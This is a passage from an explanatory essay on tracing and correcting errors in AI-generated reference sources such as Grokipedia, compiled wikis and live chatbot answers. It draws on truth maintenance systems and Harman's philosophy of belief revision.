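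Triedman and Mantzarlis found that much of Grokipedia derives from Wikipedia, so comparing several reference sites doesn't always help catch an error. If the same claim appears in ChatGPT, Grokipedia and Wikipedia, all three may be drawing on a single source.

Grokipedia's freeze made matters worse. DiResta and Robertson warned that its frozen articles could pass outdated or incorrect information into answers elsewhere.

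Ahrefs's March count may no longer reflect how much chatbots use Grokipedia. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, estimated that the site's monthly visits from search engines fell from 1.16 million in February to under 210,000 in April, and reported that its visibility in ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries had also dropped. An agency's blog is a weak source, but if its figures are right, Ahrefs counted near the peak.

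## Tracing and correcting an answer

ChatGPT cited Grokipedia when it repeated false claims about the historian Richard Evans, so he could find out where they came from. Removing them would have been harder, especially while Grokipedia wasn't processing corrections. Even if Grok had fixed the entry, a chatbot using an older copy could have kept repeating the claims.

Auditability is how far an outsider can find out where an answer came from, test it and get it corrected. It comes down to four questions:

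- Can an outsider see the claim before relying on it?
- Can they find its grounds, meaning the sources and steps behind it?
- Can they repeat the check that the claim passed?
- Can they get a correction that reaches every later answer?

| | See it first | Find its grounds | Repeat the check | Correct later answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof library | Yes | Yes, the whole proof | Yes, by rerunning the kernel | Yes, for users who update |
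| Graph with sources | Yes | Yes, a source for each triple | Partly, by rereading the source | Mostly, but duplicates may remain |
| Compiled wiki | Yes, with access to the pages | Often, in two steps | Partly, by rereading page and source | Only after fixing every page that repeats the error |
| Closed encyclopedia | Yes | Partly, through its citations | No | Only if the publisher agrees |
| Live answer | No | Often, through direct links | Partly, by rereading the linked pages | No single place to do it |

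Answers from the proof library are the easiest to trace and correct, although a cautious reader still has to judge for themselves whether a formal statement means what its author intended. When the maintainers correct a definition, the proofs that stop working show them some of the entries they need to repair. A project that stays on an old version of the library keeps the old definition.

Each claim in a graph is a separate triple, so an editor can easily see where to make a correction. Correcting the triple for the length of the Elbe corrects every answer that uses it, though a duplicate entry for "River Elbe" may keep the old figure. GPTKB has no sources for its triples, so a reader can't trace an answer back to one.

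### Two steps from the answer to the source

An answer written by RAG usually cites a passage from an original document. An answer from a compiled wiki cites a wiki page, which cites the document. Errors can enter between the document and the page or between the page and the answer, and checking one step doesn't catch errors in the other.

Cochran tested only whether answers matched the wiki pages they cited. In one case, a wiki answer about eelgrass gave a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) as 0.057, while the cited page had 0.066. The scorer caught the error because the answer and the page disagreed. If the model had instead made the same error while compiling the wiki, the page would have had 0.057 where the paper had 0.066. An answer that copied the page would then have matched its citation and passed, even though the figure was wrong.

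Checking only the page against the paper isn't enough either. In the actual case, the reader would still have received 0.057 even if the page had matched the paper perfectly. Comparing the answer directly with the paper would expose both kinds of mistake, but it wouldn't show which text needs fixing. A wrong page will mislead later readers until somebody edits it, but editing the page won't help if the model misread a correct one.

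Let *a* be the share of an answer's cited claims that the wiki pages support, and *b* the share of those page claims that the original documents support. If errors at these two steps are independent and never cancel out, the documents support a share *ab* of the answer's cited claims.

Cochran's two human annotators put *a* at 78% and 86%. If *b* were 90%, the papers would support only 70% or 77% of the wiki's cited claims. For RAG, which cited the papers directly, both annotators found support for 78%. To match RAG, the wiki pages would have to be faithful to the papers about 91% of the time using the higher value of *a*, or 100% of the time using the lower one. Each annotator's figure rests on only 50 claims, so these comparisons are rough. Cochran didn't measure *b* and names it as the main thing to study next.

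### Withdrawing a claim when its reasons fail

Sometimes an operator has to trace from a source to the claims that rely on it. When OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, anyone with a wiki compiled from all of them needed to find every page that relied on those three, directly or through other pages.

Jon Doyle built a program for this kind of problem in 1979 and called it a truth maintenance system. The name promises too much, since the program knows nothing about truth. It records the reasons for each claim and works out which claims still have support. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a reason as

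(*I*, *O*, *c*)

where *c* is the conclusion, *I* lists claims that must be in the store, and *O* lists claims that must be absent. A basic claim, which rests on no other, has a reason with both lists empty. The store keeps a claim as long as at least one chain of working reasons leads to it from basic claims without going in a circle.

Take four claims about honey. The first two are basic, and either one is enough to support the third.

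| Claim | Reasons | Clinic withdraws its leaflet | Guideline is gone too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The clinic's current leaflet advises against honey for puppies | Basic | Drop | Drop |
| 2. The current veterinary guideline advises against honey for puppies | Basic | Keep | Drop |
| 3. Puppies should not have honey | Claim 1; or claim 2 | Keep | Drop |
| 4. The honey biscuit recipe is unsuitable for puppies | Claim 3 | Keep | Drop |

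The program accepts claims 1 and 2, then adds claim 3, which claim 1 supports, and claim 4, which claim 3 supports. When the clinic withdraws its leaflet, the operator deletes the reason for claim 1 and the program starts again from claim 2. Claim 2 also supports claim 3, so the warning and the note on the recipe both stay. A system that deleted everything connected with the leaflet would have lost good advice.

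If the guideline's publisher then withdraws it as well, the program has nothing to start from, so claims 3 and 4 are dropped too. The store now has no answer to the question, which doesn't mean that puppies can have honey. Logicians call dropping a claim without asserting its opposite "contraction", as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains. An assistant that treats the missing warning as permission would give dangerous advice, even though the withdrawal was correct.

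The rule against circles also matters. Suppose somebody had recorded claim 4 as another reason for claim 3, perhaps because the honey page cited the recipe page. If the program only checked whether each claim had a reason, claims 3 and 4 would keep each other in the store forever. The program instead works upwards from basic claims, so it never reaches either one. Compiled wikis can easily acquire such circles when their owners save answers as new pages.

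The list *O* allows for exceptions. For example, the operator could let the leaflet support claim 3 only while the store contains no newer leaflet from the same clinic. According to Doyle, when no reason has an exception, the time needed for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of claims, and usually much more slowly. With exceptions, it can grow exponentially.

De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead labelled each claim with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. If claims 1 and 2 are the assumptions, claims 3 and 4 both have the label {1}, {2}, meaning that either document is enough. A claim that needed both documents would have the label {1, 2}. When the leaflet is withdrawn, the program ignores every set that contains 1 and can tell at once which claims still hold, because they have at least one set left.

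De Kleer's version can also hold sources that contradict each other. If another clinic's leaflet allows honey for puppies, the program can store it as a third assumption and work out what follows from each leaflet separately. Doyle's version accepts or rejects each claim for the whole store, so it is less suited to a reader who wants to compare the leaflets.

In both systems, the program that drew a conclusion also supplied the reason for it. A store written in ordinary prose has no such record, so somebody has to work out which claims depend on which. Several 2026 projects use language models to do this for AI agents' memories. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes Tether, a system in which a model extracts the reasons from dialogue but sees only part of the store at a time.

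These models can mistake a shared topic for a real dependence. *TRACE* (2026) therefore uses a scanner to propose many pairs in which a later observation might invalidate an earlier statement, and a verifier to check each pair against the original observations. For example, a traveller's later remark about trains doesn't invalidate the existing itinerary, but a change of destination does invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination.

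*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) adds a check for other support before dropping a claim, as Doyle's rule requires. The paper acknowledges that wrong judgements about which claims depend on others can still cause missed or unnecessary revisions. A proof library avoids this problem because each formal proof names exactly the theorems it uses.

Withdrawing a claim also shouldn't erase it. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past. Someone investigating why a vet gave certain advice last year needs to know what the leaflet contained then.

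### Harman's case for forgetting reasons

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people don't need to keep track of their reasons in this way. According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman held that people generally can't remember why they came to believe something and shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need. If a belief were acceptable only while its holder could produce the original justification, people would have to give up most of what they believe, which Harman thought absurd. He held that people should abandon a belief only if they come to think that the reasons for it were no good.

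Most of this doesn't carry over to a machine. Storing three 100-byte reasons for each of a million claims would take 300 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Doyle adds that a program doesn't have to imitate human psychology to be useful, and that it can record reasons without constantly consulting them. A store's operator could leave the reasons untouched until a source fails.

Harman's own rule also works badly without records. A person may remember enough to recognise that a belief was based on a discredited test. But if a store has kept no reasons, its operator can learn that a leaflet was wrong and still be unable to find the claims that came from it. The rule's condition for dropping those claims would hardly ever be met, however bad the reasons for them were.

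Harman also relied on experiments in which people kept a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fictitious. Johnson (1988), in *Gilbert Harman Change in View*, wonders whether such people really keep beliefs without support, since Karen, the woman in Harman's example, might think the experimenter is lying when he reveals the deception. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that keeping the belief is irrational even by Harman's standard, because the person has positively learned that the grounds were bad. Either way, a habit found in people is a poor guide to how an operator should design a store.

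Peter Gärdenfors, another critic of recording reasons, had a more practical objection, which Doyle quotes. He thought recording them took far more effort than it was worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He may be right about one person's beliefs, but in a store of a million claims that each change once in five years on average, about 180,000 will be out of date after a year.

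Feldman's objection to Harman is more of a challenge to those who want to record everything. Feldman no longer knew how he had first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right, which gave him a new reason to keep this one. Human checkers rated 94.5% of a sample of GPTKB 2.0's triples true, which is likewise some reason to believe a triple that has no source. However, this reason applies equally to every triple in the graph, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to withdraw.

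Identifying and checking the reasons for each claim still takes work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping each claim's source, version and reason, along with any unresolved failed checks. It also considers a strict rule under which the store accepts an update only after everything the update depends on has passed its checks. In the paper's model, this rule prevents damage from bad updates but can hold back useful ones. For a page of urgent drug warnings, the delay might do more harm than an occasional error.

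### Grokipedia's unstable record

Grokipedia once published much of what an auditor would want through a public feed that showed edits as they happened. DiResta and Robertson found an archived copy from 12 January 2026 that showed the feed working, with a running count of approved edits. A copy from 5 March showed only an error page. The Tow Center had collected its data on Grok's editing from this feed, so its disappearance also stopped anyone from extending that study in the same way.

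Each article still had a log of suggested edits, but the logs turned out to be unreliable. Grok seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Each suggestion was attached to a highlighted stretch of text, and the rewrite apparently removed or changed many of those stretches. The logging system then changed the status of suggestions Grok had accepted to rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found."

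For example, the Tow Center's data lists ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales from the week of the launch, all approved. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes.

This looks more like careless programming than concealment, but it damages the record just as badly. Anyone who calculates Grok's approval rate from the current logs will probably get a figure that is too low. Contributors may also conclude that Grok rejected corrections it had used. That could discourage the most active contributors, and Grok depends heavily on them for human suggestions. Just 13 users made 42.6% of these, and the most active submitted more than 8,000.

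DiResta and Robertson could detect the relabelling only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy. A log is weak evidence of what a publisher did if the publisher can rewrite it without trace.

Wikipedia's record is much harder to change unnoticed. Readers can see an article's earlier versions, its reversed edits and the arguments on its talk page. DiResta and Robertson quote an analysis in PNAS which concludes that this openness "renders bias visible and contestable". Articles can still be wrong, but when Bayer found errors in featured articles he could correct them himself, and anyone who doubts his corrections can look up what he changed.

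Saeed and Razniewski released LLMpedia's prompts, articles, verdicts and code under a licence that permits reuse, and each page has a permanent address. On an audited page, a reader can see each sampled claim next to its verdict and the evidence, and can decide whether the judge was right. Anyone with suitable hardware could also rerun the DeepSeek and Llama models, but rerunning gpt-5-mini, which wrote most of the articles, depends on OpenAI continuing to offer it.

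LLMpedia's pages show how the model arrived at a subject but don't give grounds for their claims. The entry on the Association for Computational Linguistics, for instance, came from a link in the entry on the American Educational Research Association, four links from Vannevar Bush. This path explains why the page exists but gives no reason to believe its claim that the association was founded in 1962. Most pages also have no audit to make up for the lack of a source.

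### Auditing live answers

Live answers can leave a better record than Grokipedia does. A provider can save a transcript with the question, the model's version, the searches, copies of the fetched pages and the final answer. An outsider with that transcript could check each claim against the text the model had. Broadcasters and fact-checkers have audited live assistants on a large scale with much less information.

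RAG's citations are also more direct, since they usually point to the original source instead of a compiled page. In Cochran's experiment, 88% of the claims in RAG's answers had a citation, compared with 76% in the wiki's.

A live system can also use truth maintenance. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that records which statements in a conversation depend on which others and checks each proposed reply before the user sees it. Suppose an owner says her dog is four years old, then corrects this to four months. The program finds everything that depended on the dog being an adult, including the advice about honey, and flags a new reply that still relies on that assumption. It keeps statements that don't depend on the dog's age, such as the clinic's opening hours. As with a store, it can find only recorded dependencies.

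But a transcript doesn't exist until the answer is generated, so nobody can inspect the text in advance. Transcripts also contain whatever the user typed, such as details of an illness, so a provider can't simply publish them for others to check.

Freshly generated answers also have no single place where an error can be corrected. If the false claim came from a web page, the page's owner can fix it, but the model may find the same claim on another page next time. If it came from the model's weights, the provider has to retrain the model or find some way to override the claim. Fact-checkers such as Full Fact can publish a correction, but they have no stored entry to change.

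A company whose assistant answers only from the company's own documents is in a better position because it can correct a faulty document, and later answers that draw on that document will start from the corrected text.
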